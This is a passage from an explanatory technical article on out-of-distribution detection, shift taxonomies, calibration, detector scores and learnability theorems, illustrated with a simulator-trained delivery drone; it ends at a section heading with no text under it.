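# Out-of-distribution detection and self-reported uncertainty in learned decision systems

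## What does it mean for a situation to lie outside a system's training?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a trained system faces a situation unlike the ones it learned from. It applies to any learned decision system, meaning a program whose choices come from training on data or in a simulator, such as a game player, a driving system or a language model that gives advice. These programs return an answer to nearly any input, even when their training has no bearing on it, and the answer looks much the same either way. Engineers who want a warning can compare the input with the training data or have the system report how uncertain its answer is, as a number or in words.

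Suppose the makers of a delivery drone train it in a simulator, where it flies between buildings and learns to set parcels down on marked pads. They then fly it in a real city.

### Where the training distribution ends

The drone's training distribution is the range of situations in its simulated flights and how often each one came up. If rain fell in one simulated flight out of ten thousand, rain is part of the training distribution, but the drone has had little chance to learn from it. An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source than the training data. Developers often assume that this never happens, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the closed-world assumption. The assumption soon fails when a machine moves from a controlled setting to a city street.

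Nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a network that sorted 94% of ordinary test photographs correctly and turned up the brightness in steps. Accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Whoever builds a test has to choose which step is the first to count as out-of-distribution (OOD), because the pictures alone don't determine it. One clean option is to call a batch of inputs OOD once the system's accuracy on it drops below a fixed level. But this can't classify a single input, such as the one picture available to a drone above a rooftop.

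Engineers also define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which they intend the system to work. This domain may not match the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a system built to read European road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside its domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it, even though the system may never have properly learned that sign. Training data can also fall outside the domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 synthetic training images of runways against the domain for an aircraft-landing task and found that only about 64% were inside it.

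### What can change

Here x is an input and y is its correct answer. For a system that acts, s is the state of the world, a is the action, and s′ is the state that follows.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | The drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | p(x), how often each input occurs | p(y given x), the correct answer to each input | Simulated flights took place by day, real ones at dusk |
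| Changed frequencies of outcomes (label shift) | p(y), how often each answer is correct | p(x given y), what each case looks like | One pad in 50 was blocked in the simulator, one in 5 is in the city |
| New categories (semantic shift) | The set of possible answers | The old categories | The city has cranes, and the simulator had none |
| Changed consequences (dynamics shift) | p(s′ given s and a), what an action leads to | What each state looks like | The same throttle gives less lift |

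Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat new categories as the standard case of semantic shift, while Hodge and colleagues classify them as label shift. Hodge and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes, as it would for the drone if the city banned landings on school roofs.

A change in how often situations occur can cause harm even when no individual input is unusual. Suppose the drone fails to detect one in ten blocked pads. It would try to land on an obstacle once in 500 deliveries at the simulator's rate of blocked pads and once in 50 at the city's rate, even though the simulator could have produced every image it sees.

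Changes in the consequences of an action are even harder to detect. Motor torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulators rarely model any of these effects. At a street corner, a drone with an old battery could therefore climb more slowly than it did in any simulated flight, even though the camera image, speed, height and throttle command are all ordinary. A detector that scores each reading separately would miss this, because only the relation between the command and its result is new, and no one can observe that relation until the drone has acted. If the error then builds up, the drone may drift into positions that do look unusual, but by then the warning may be late.

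Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, set out where such changes can enter. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and its product is a policy, the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. With o for what the agent observes and r for the reward, they factor one step of interaction as follows, where the bar reads "given":

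p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can shift separately: the starting state, the sensors, the way the hardware runs the policy, the consequences of actions, the reward. An older and coarser scheme, in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has just sensory anomalies, which alter observations, and semantic anomalies, which alter the dynamics. (For image classifiers, "semantic" means new categories, a regular source of confusion.)

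Two shifts can mask each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, the agent starts on the left in 70% of runs, and its camera accurately shows which side it is on. Later, it starts on the left in only 30% of runs, but the camera now swaps left and right. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, so its observations have the same distribution as before. The change can be detected only when the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

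### Three questions that come apart

People who ask whether a system is "out of its depth" may be asking whether the input is unusual (the novelty question), whether the system's answer is likely to be wrong (the error question), or whether the simulator matches reality (the fidelity question).

A classifier can be right about unusual inputs and wrong about familiar ones. The network still got 80% of the brightened photographs right at the first step. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every OOD image and no others, and counted how many of the classifier's mistakes it would catch. The median share caught was below 93% when the OOD images showed new categories, and lower when they were altered images. The remaining mistakes were on familiar inputs. Confidence is no substitute for a novelty check, because a classifier that has learned only to tell cats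 from dogs may label an aeroplane with great confidence, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

The runway experiment shows why an unusual input should not be confused with one the system will get wrong. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues made an error on 20.2% of test images. A monitor that checked only whether properties such as brightness and saturation were unusual caught a fifth of those errors, but it also rejected correctly handled images amounting to 15% of the whole test set. Adding checks on the operating domain and the detector's internal signals caught about half of the errors, but raised the share of correctly handled images rejected to 31% of the test set. These monitors were deliberately simple, so more sophisticated ones may do better. For robots, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts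 with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) explicitly aims to detect changes that hurt performance and ignore those that do not.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, |J(sim) − J(real)|, where J is a policy's average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. This literature also calls the performance gap the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, since a robust policy can succeed despite the differences. Policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. But fidelity does not guarantee good performance, since a delivery drone that misses one landing pad in ten both in the simulator and in the city has a performance gap of zero.

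The remaining distinction is between novelty and fidelity. In the old battery example, the inputs were ordinary but the simulator was wrong. Now suppose the simulator handles crosswinds correctly, but the engineers never ran a flight with a strong one. The first strong crosswind is then new to the drone, though the simulator would have predicted its effects well, and the remedy is more simulated flights. *Physical AI* (2026) counts both cases as parts of the reality gap, calling the first a dynamics gap and the second a distribution gap, and stresses that each needs its own remedy. To check for a dynamics gap, it suggests replaying identical commands in the simulator and on the hardware and comparing the responses.

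### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data there is. For example, gusts that change from minute to minute make a landing uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data could reduce it. An example is the uncertainty of landing on a roofing material that was absent from the simulator.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state. Measuring an additional variable can also reduce the aleatoric part, according to *JUCAL* (2026). For the drone, that could mean fitting a wind sensor.

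The usual way to put numbers on the split starts from several models that all fit the data:

uncertainty of the averaged prediction = average uncertainty of each model + disagreement between models

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average term is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement term is the epistemic part. If two models both give a landing a 50% chance of success, the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives 0% and the other 100%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. This second result is contested. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) contrasts it with a definition based on how many models remain plausible, which puts the epistemic uncertainty close to zero because only two candidates are left.

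Whether more data reduces uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In the second, a hidden fact fixes the outcome. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it. Suppose the drone's landing gear either grips on ice or does not, and dry landings give no clue which. A million more dry landings, or more time in a simulator that has no ice, would not answer the question, but one landing on ice would.

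### Scores, alarms and error rates

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data. A detector flags the input when its score passes a threshold that a person must set.

A detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it scores a random novel case above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a detector gives four familiar landing sites scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two novel ones scores of 3.5 and 5. The novel site scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of a novel and a familiar site, so the AUROC is 0.875. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard detector reached an AUROC of 0.537.

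AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working drone uses only one. To catch both novel sites, that threshold must be below 3.5, so the familiar site with a score of 4 also raises an alarm. The false-positive rate at 95% detection measures such false alarms as the share of familiar cases that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for acting agents, reports both measures. The same detector ranked best on both for eight of nine kinds of anomaly, the exception being a change in the consequences of actions.

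Published figures under this name need checking, because some authors set the threshold so that 95% of *familiar* cases pass and then report the share of novel cases that also pass. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) documents studies that cite one another and switch between the two conventions without explanation.

Neither measure accounts for how rare novel inputs are. If one camera frame in a thousand is novel, a detector that catches 95% of novel frames and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones in 100,000 frames.

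### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency, so that claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time. To measure it, group past claims by stated confidence and count the hits. Here are invented figures for 1,000 landings:

| Stated confidence | Landings | Successful | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 200 | 142 | 71% | 9 points |
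| 95% | 700 | 588 | 84% | 11 points |

This drone is overconfident, most of all when its stated confidence is highest. Its expected calibration error, the average of the gaps weighted by the number of landings, is 9.7 points.

Confidence reports can have a low calibration error and still be useless for telling good landings from bad ones. The drone succeeded in 788 of 1,000 landings, so a report of 78.8% before every flight would have been perfectly calibrated on this record but would have singled out none of the bad landings. The hit rates also describe only the flights they were measured on, so good calibration in the simulator is no evidence of good calibration in the city.

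### Where the field came from

Statisticians have studied outliers and anomalies for many decades, but the deep-learning branch of this work is young. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Hendrycks and Gimpel, showed that the highest probability a classifier assigns to any category tends to be lower for mistakes and for OOD inputs than for correct answers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", although Yang and colleagues date it to 2017. A follow-up, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), cut the share of novel images wrongly accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

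Hendrycks and Gimpel treated mistakes and OOD inputs as two related problems. Much of the later work scored detectors only on how well they detected novelty, and Guérin and colleagues objected to this in 2022. Li and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that a classifier trained only on familiar categories need not learn what distinguishes other things from them. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) find that models trained on images and text together have made the distinctions between novelty, anomaly and OOD detection less clear, and that some neighbouring fields have become less active or merged.

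## How does a system spot an input unlike its training data, and what does it miss?

Most detectors are added to a trained classifier, such as a network that sorts images into categories. They leave the network unchanged and compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score from numbers it already produces. Other detectors use a separate model of the data. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar input, so some signs are reversed from the original papers.

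### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per category, called a logit. Write f_c(x) for the logit of category c on input x. The softmax function turns the logits into confidences that add up to 1:

p_c(x) = exp f_c(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x)

The baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 uses only the largest of these confidences:

softmax score = 1 − max_c p_c(x)

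The energy score skips the division and works with the logits themselves:

energy score = −log Σ_c exp f_c(x)

Suppose the drone's classifier has two categories, clear pad and blocked pad, and two camera images give these results:

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| (12, 10) | 0.88 | 0.12 | −12.13 |

For the logits (2, 0), the softmax confidence is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. The logits (12, 10) give the same confidence because a factor of e¹⁰ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Adding 10 to both logits therefore leaves the softmax confidence unchanged but lowers the energy score by exactly 10. If familiar pads usually produce logits around (12, 10), the energy score distinguishes the weak (2, 0) response from them, while the softmax score does not. But ordinary training does not guarantee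 that unfamiliar images produce weak responses, and on some networks the energy score performs worse than softmax.

Both measures give a low score to an unfamiliar image that produces large, lopsided logits, and so miss it. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, attribute this to the geometry of the logits. A category's logit depends only on how far the network's internal description of the image extends in one direction. It ignores everything at right angles to that direction, including whatever might have shown that the image did not belong.

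### Scores from the network's features

Just before the logits, the network computes a list of numbers called features, which is its internal description of the image. The list has 768 entries in one common network and 2,048 in another. Feature-based scores measure how far the features z(x) of a new image x are from those of the training images.

For the Mahalanobis distance, an engineer computes the average features μ_c of each category and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together:

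Mahalanobis score = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

The matrix rescales distance according to how much each feature normally varies. If two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image 2 units from the average along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

The formula treats each category as one cloud and gives all the clouds the same shape. A nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption:

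nearest-neighbour score = distance from z(x) to the k-th closest training example

Nearest-neighbour detection requires a stored bank of training features. When those features have many dimensions, a few stored points can become the nearest neighbours of many others, an effect known as hubness. Novel images may then appear misleadingly close to familiar ones.

### Scores from a model of the data

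A generative model learns to assign a probability density p(x) to each possible image. The density score is simply

density score = −log p(x)

Reconstruction scores use a model r that tries to restore a damaged image:

reconstruction score = ‖x − r(x)‖

*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to detect unfamiliar images by damaging them and checking how well a model restores them. One hides part of the image and has a network fill in the gap. The other adds noise and has a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, restore the image. Both assume that a model trained on landing pads will restore a landing pad well and a crane badly. Almost any picture comes back intact if very little noise is added, but too much noise may make the restored picture unrelated to the original, even when the original was familiar.

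### How the scores compare

Much current work uses OpenOOD, a benchmark that pairs each familiar dataset with fixed sets of novel images, divided into near sets that resemble the familiar data and far sets that do not. The near sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and surface textures.

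In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 18 detectors. The familiar data was ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives AUROC for near novelty first, then far novelty. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbouring patches. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, which compare patches with one another.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
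|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.74 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Energy | 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.79 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to unit length | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.79 / 0.94 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| ASH (sets weak features to zero, then recomputes the logits) | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.45 |

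The ranking depends heavily on the network. ASH is the best of these six on ResNet-50 but no better than guessing on the two transformers. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute this failure to ASH's assumption that most features are close to zero for any given image, which holds for many convolutional networks but not for transformers. The plain Mahalanobis distance does well on ViT-B/16 but barely beats guessing on near novelty with ResNet-50. Scaling every feature vector to the same length corrects most of that weakness.

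Near novelty remains hard to detect even for the better scores. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel images, the scaled Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16 wrongly flags 25% of familiar images for far novelty and 66% for near novelty. Shin and Kim's explanation is that a near image activates the features typical of its assigned category much as a real member would, whereas a far image mostly fails to activate them. They add a signal that measures how unusual an image is along the 16 directions most active for its assigned category. At half weight, this signal improved near detection in all 126 combinations of detector and network that they tried. It raised softmax's near-detection score on ViT-B/16 from 0.74 to 0.78, a real gain, though most of the problem remains.

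Improving detection of far novelty can also make detection of near novelty worse. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a score based on distance to category centres greatly improved detection on far sets, especially textures, but consistently worsened it on SSB-hard, a near set for ImageNet. Models trained on images and text together also detect far novelty better than near novelty. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.97 on textures and 0.84 on NINCO, another near set.

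Benchmark designers label images "near" or "far" by their own judgement of similarity to the familiar data, and far images need not be easier to detect. *AOE* (2026) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the softmax baseline scored 0.80 on near images and 0.78 on far ones.

Yang, Kim and Bahk tested 16 scoring methods on five combinations of network and dataset and found that no existing method was best on all five. The nearest-neighbour method scored 0.82 on a small convolutional network but 0.45, worse than guessing, on a vision transformer. Much of that drop was due to the setup, because the transformer's detector had only about 1% of the training images to compare with. With all of them, it scored 0.78. Their own method adds the energy to a measure of the part of the features that the logit ignores. It came first in three of the five settings, averaged 0.85 and never fell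 below 0.81.

These comparisons mostly leave out density and reconstruction methods, which need a second model. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that density models can take more resources to train and often detect unfamiliar inputs less well than classifier scores do. A diffusion model can be competitive if the detector uses more than one statistic. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, recorded several statistics at each stage of noise removal and matched or beat leading detectors on image and tabular data.

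### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues accept that these scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but object that the scores do not measure the chance that an image came from a different source than the training data. A feature-based score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and a logit-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about which familiar label to assign. Li and colleagues argue that adjusting the formulas cannot fix this.

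In the simplest demonstration, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks sorted those three categories with 95% accuracy. Telling cats from trucks and aeroplanes does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. As a result, the Mahalanobis distance barely detected dogs as out-of-distribution, with an AUROC of 0.537. Any other score computed from the same features, including one based on logits, would face the same overlap.

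To see how much this problem affects larger networks, Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on features labeled as coming from familiar or novel images, whereas a real detector has no such labels. On the harder novel sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as the minimum for any feature-based method, though this minimum is approximate because a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot. The error falls slowly as networks get larger. For the largest network they tested, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was still over 5% on a near set called ImageNet-OOD.

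The remaining errors come from features that separate the groups but are obscured by the many that do not. Li and colleagues compressed the features to between 32 and 256 combined directions and used the novel images to pick the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, the choice can only be made once novel images are available, and it does not carry over to other kinds of images. On one network, directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

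Logit-based scores can flag familiar inputs as novel and also miss novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, so a classifier rightly has low confidence in any one label, even though the photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these images with ImageNet-OOD, logit-based scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. Conversely, a network trained on ImageNet was so confident about pictures of striped surfaces that detection was close to chance. Detection also failed for a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, at least 95% of novel pairs from a dataset of image captions also passed, which is no better than a detector that ignores its input.

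Li and colleagues also tested several common repairs:

- **Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be unsure on a sample of outside images. It improved detection of most new categories but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar ones, which the classifier should have handled.
- **An extra "other" category** worked when the novel images resembled the examples of "other" in training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as novel and failed on hamsters and mice.
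- **Pre-training on more varied images** generally helped. Some of the largest gains on ImageNet-OOD, though, came from networks whose pre-training data included the collection from which that test set is drawn.

They extend the criticism to ensembles and Bayesian methods as well, since those too measure uncertainty about the label.

The critique applies most strongly to novel inputs that are close to the training data. Far images usually also differ in ways that matter for sorting familiar categories, which would explain why scores that measure the wrong thing reach AUROC values above 0.9. The result of Yang, Kim and Bahk partly weakens the critique, because it shows that a classifier can retain more information than its training required. The portion of the features that the logit ignores carried information about membership, and on its own it detected novelty slightly better than energy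 did, with an average AUROC of 0.813 against 0.806. But their combined score trailed the best competitor by two points when the familiar data were CIFAR-100 and the novel data were CIFAR-10, and they acknowledge that such similar datasets share the structure the score depends on.

### Two kinds of novelty, two opposite detectors

A one-dimensional example shows the core of the argument. Suppose the drone's detector uses only image brightness, on a scale where training images average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The unfamiliar images could be of glare, with brightness averaging 2, or of dusk, averaging −2, with the same spread as the training images in either case. Li and colleagues use an abstract version of the glare case, and the dusk case is its mirror image.

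The best possible score for a known kind of novelty is the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar). This ratio is exp(2x − 2) for glare, which increases with brightness x, and exp(−2x − 2) for dusk, which decreases with x.

| Detector | AUROC for glare | AUROC for dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Flags bright images | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Flags dark images | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Flags distance from the average | 0.86 | 0.86 |

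The ideal detector for glare ranks almost every dusk image as more familiar than the training images. The training data are the same whether the system later encounters glare or dusk, so collecting more of them cannot help determine which detector to install. Flagging any departure from the average is a sensible compromise, and in one dimension it performs only 0.06 worse.

Not knowing how novel inputs will differ hurts detection far more when there are many dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features and the novelty shifts one of them by two standard deviations. If nobody knows which one, a detector can add up the squared distances over all 1,000, but its AUROC is only about 0.53 because the ordinary variation of the other 999 swamps the shift. A detector that uses only the shifted feature, in the right direction, reaches 0.92. Li and colleagues exposed this gap when they chose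 features with knowledge of the novel data.

Developers might hope to close it by fitting the detector to some examples of novelty. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured what such fitting achieves. They fitted detectors of increasing flexibility to novel images and tested them in two ways: on further images from the same novel dataset, which is the usual check, and on a novel dataset that the fit had never included. For a linear detector on the full set of features, the results were:

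| Familiar data | Same novel dataset | Unseen novel dataset | Reference score fitted to no novel data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-100, detectors fitted to novel images were worse at spotting unseen kinds of novelty than a formula that used no novel images. The fitted detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Adding parameters had little effect on how much of their improvement carried over to unseen kinds of novelty. It mattered more whether a detector could respond to an input's closeness to one named category, since that lets it learn the peculiarities of a dataset. Choosing a single constant on a validation set, as is common in the field, did not inflate measured performance in this way.

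Any detector that reduces an input to one number can also miss some changes in the data. Jaziri and colleagues prove that if different inputs share the same score, there are distributions that differ from the training distribution, and from each other, yet produce exactly the same spread of scores. One way to construct such a distribution is to make some of the inputs that share a score more common and others correspondingly rarer. A test based on that score alone then raises alarms on the changed data exactly as often as on familiar data. The effect is milder in practice. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Jaziri and colleagues found that several scores separated butterflies, digits and altered photographs from the familiar images, but the scores of these novel groups overlapped so much that they were a poor guide to which kind of novelty had occurred.

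### Why a generative model can prefer foreign images

Generative models can also miss unfamiliar inputs, even though they learn about the data instead of the boundaries between labels. Researchers have repeatedly found such models assigning higher density to images unlike their training data than to the training images themselves. Part of the reason is that density measures probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions the regions where it is highest may contain almost no data.

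Even a perfect model of the training data can assign a higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to typical training inputs. For example, suppose the training pictures have 10,000 pixels, each drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. A picture's log-density is then below the maximum by half the sum of its pixels' squared deviations from mid-grey, which is about 5,000 for a typical training picture. For a typical picture with half the contrast, the squared deviations are a quarter as large, so the gap is only about 1,250. The model therefore gives the low-contrast picture a density about e³⁷⁵⁰ times higher. A uniform mid-grey picture has the highest density of all, though the training source would almost never produce one.

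Real models add their own errors. Li and colleagues report that normalizing flows, which compute density exactly, tend to focus on how neighbouring pixels relate and neglect what the picture shows. A smooth image unlike the training data can then receive a high density because each pixel is easy to predict from the next. Reconstruction has a similar problem. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them, and its reconstruction loss was a very poor detector for that set, though it did decently on wildlife photographs.

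One proposed fix is to test whether an input is typical, meaning that it resembles what the source usually produces, instead of whether its density is high. The result depends on which statistic the test uses. In the 10,000-pixel example, the square root of the summed squares is almost always close to 100. A grey rectangle has a value of 0 and fails, but a uniformly bright rectangle with every pixel at 1 has a value of exactly 100 and passes. Testing the average pixel value gives the opposite results, because the grey rectangle's average of 0 is typical and the bright rectangle's average of 1 is 100 standard deviations too high.

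Even the right level of detail for a model depends on what it is meant to detect. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures breeds faithfully will then score dogs as far more novel than cats, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals that are neither.

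A better model of the data can therefore be a worse detector. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to ImageNet features and then degraded it in steps. At every step, it fit the familiar data less well and detected ImageNet-OOD better. In the brightness example too, the accurate density model in effect flags images by their distance from the average, and it scores 0.86 for glare. A badly wrong model centred on extreme darkness would rank images by brightness and score 0.92.

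### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about these difficulties in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In their setting, an algorithm receives examples from the familiar source only and must choose a rule from some class, such as the rules a given neural network can express. Detection counts as learnable if, as the examples accumulate, the algorithm's error approaches that of the best rule in the class at a guaranteed rate, for every combination of familiar and novel sources under consideration. Their results cover both the error rate of a rule and the AUROC of a score.

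If every combination is possible, detection is not learnable for any class of rules worth considering, because both sources can produce the same input. Whether to flag such an input depends on how common novel inputs are, which can't be learned from familiar examples. The theorem for AUROC assumes only that two of the scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, as the glare and dusk detectors do.

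Ruling out overlap does not settle the matter. Suppose the familiar and novel sources never produce the same input. Detection is still not learnable, in terms of error rate, under three assumptions:

- For every input, some rule in the class flags it.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a rule in the class can accept as familiar.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, based on the largest set of points that the rules can divide in every possible way.

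In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning succeeds. It does not guarantee this for out-of-distribution detection, because the training data contains no out-of-distribution examples. Fang and colleagues find that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs technically meet that condition, but the obvious way to exploit it, remembering every familiar photograph and flagging the rest, would take more examples than anyone could collect.

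Fang and colleagues get their positive results by narrowing the possibilities. If there are only finitely many possible familiar sources and the inputs lie within a bounded range, detection is learnable, in terms of error rate, exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each familiar source, a single rule must be able to come as close as desired to the best result both on the familiar data and on every kind of novelty that might accompany it. Suppose the drone's training images all have brightness between −1 and 1, and novel images always fall below −1.5 or above 1.5. A rule that accepts anything between −1.25 and 1.25 is then right about both glare and dusk. No such rule exists in the overlapping version of the example. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm will work everywhere and that developers need different ones for different settings. They are more optimistic about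 far novelty, where images differ clearly in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri give a more hopeful account. They point out that the guarantee in the earlier theorems, which they call uniform learnability, is demanding because it fixes in advance how many examples will suffice in every permitted case. Non-uniform learnability still requires the algorithm to stop and deliver an accurate rule, but the number of examples may depend on the case.

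Separation between the sources is still not enough to pass this easier test. Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen the negative result and disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when learning is possible. If 10% of inputs are novel and we assume only that the sources never overlap, no method can guarantee an expected error below 9%, while a detector that never raises an alarm has an error of just 10%.

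Detection is easier if the developer knows a distance τ such that every novel input is more than τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region. This makes far novelty learnable in the non-uniform sense. If the developer also knows a limit on how far the familiar data extend, the number of examples needed has a fixed bound, and detection is uniformly learnable too.

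A detector can learn to spot near novelty, where no gap is guaranteed between familiar and novel inputs, if probabilities change smoothly. If the density of novel inputs is zero at every familiar point and cannot rise steeply, few novel inputs fall close to any training example, so the detector can accept inputs within smaller balls around the training examples. If instead the density of familiar inputs is smooth, the detector can estimate it and accept the regions where it is high. Again, the familiar and novel sources must not overlap, and the developer must know in advance how quickly the density can change.

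Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. That is plausible for handwritten digits among photographs. It is less reassuring for a drone operator, who has no obvious way to learn the size of the gap before the novelty appears. In a space with thousands of dimensions, covering the familiar region could also take too many balls to fill. The separation must also exist in whatever representation the detector uses. Photographs of cats and dogs do not overlap as images, but they did overlap in the features of the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

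## How does a neural network put a number on what it does not know?

Many different networks would fit the drone's simulated flights equally well. Their outputs would mostly match in situations like those flights but might differ for an unfamiliar roof, where the drone's choice would depend on which network the engineers happened to train. Most estimates of epistemic uncertainty try to measure how much the outputs differ.

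### Four ways to produce the estimate

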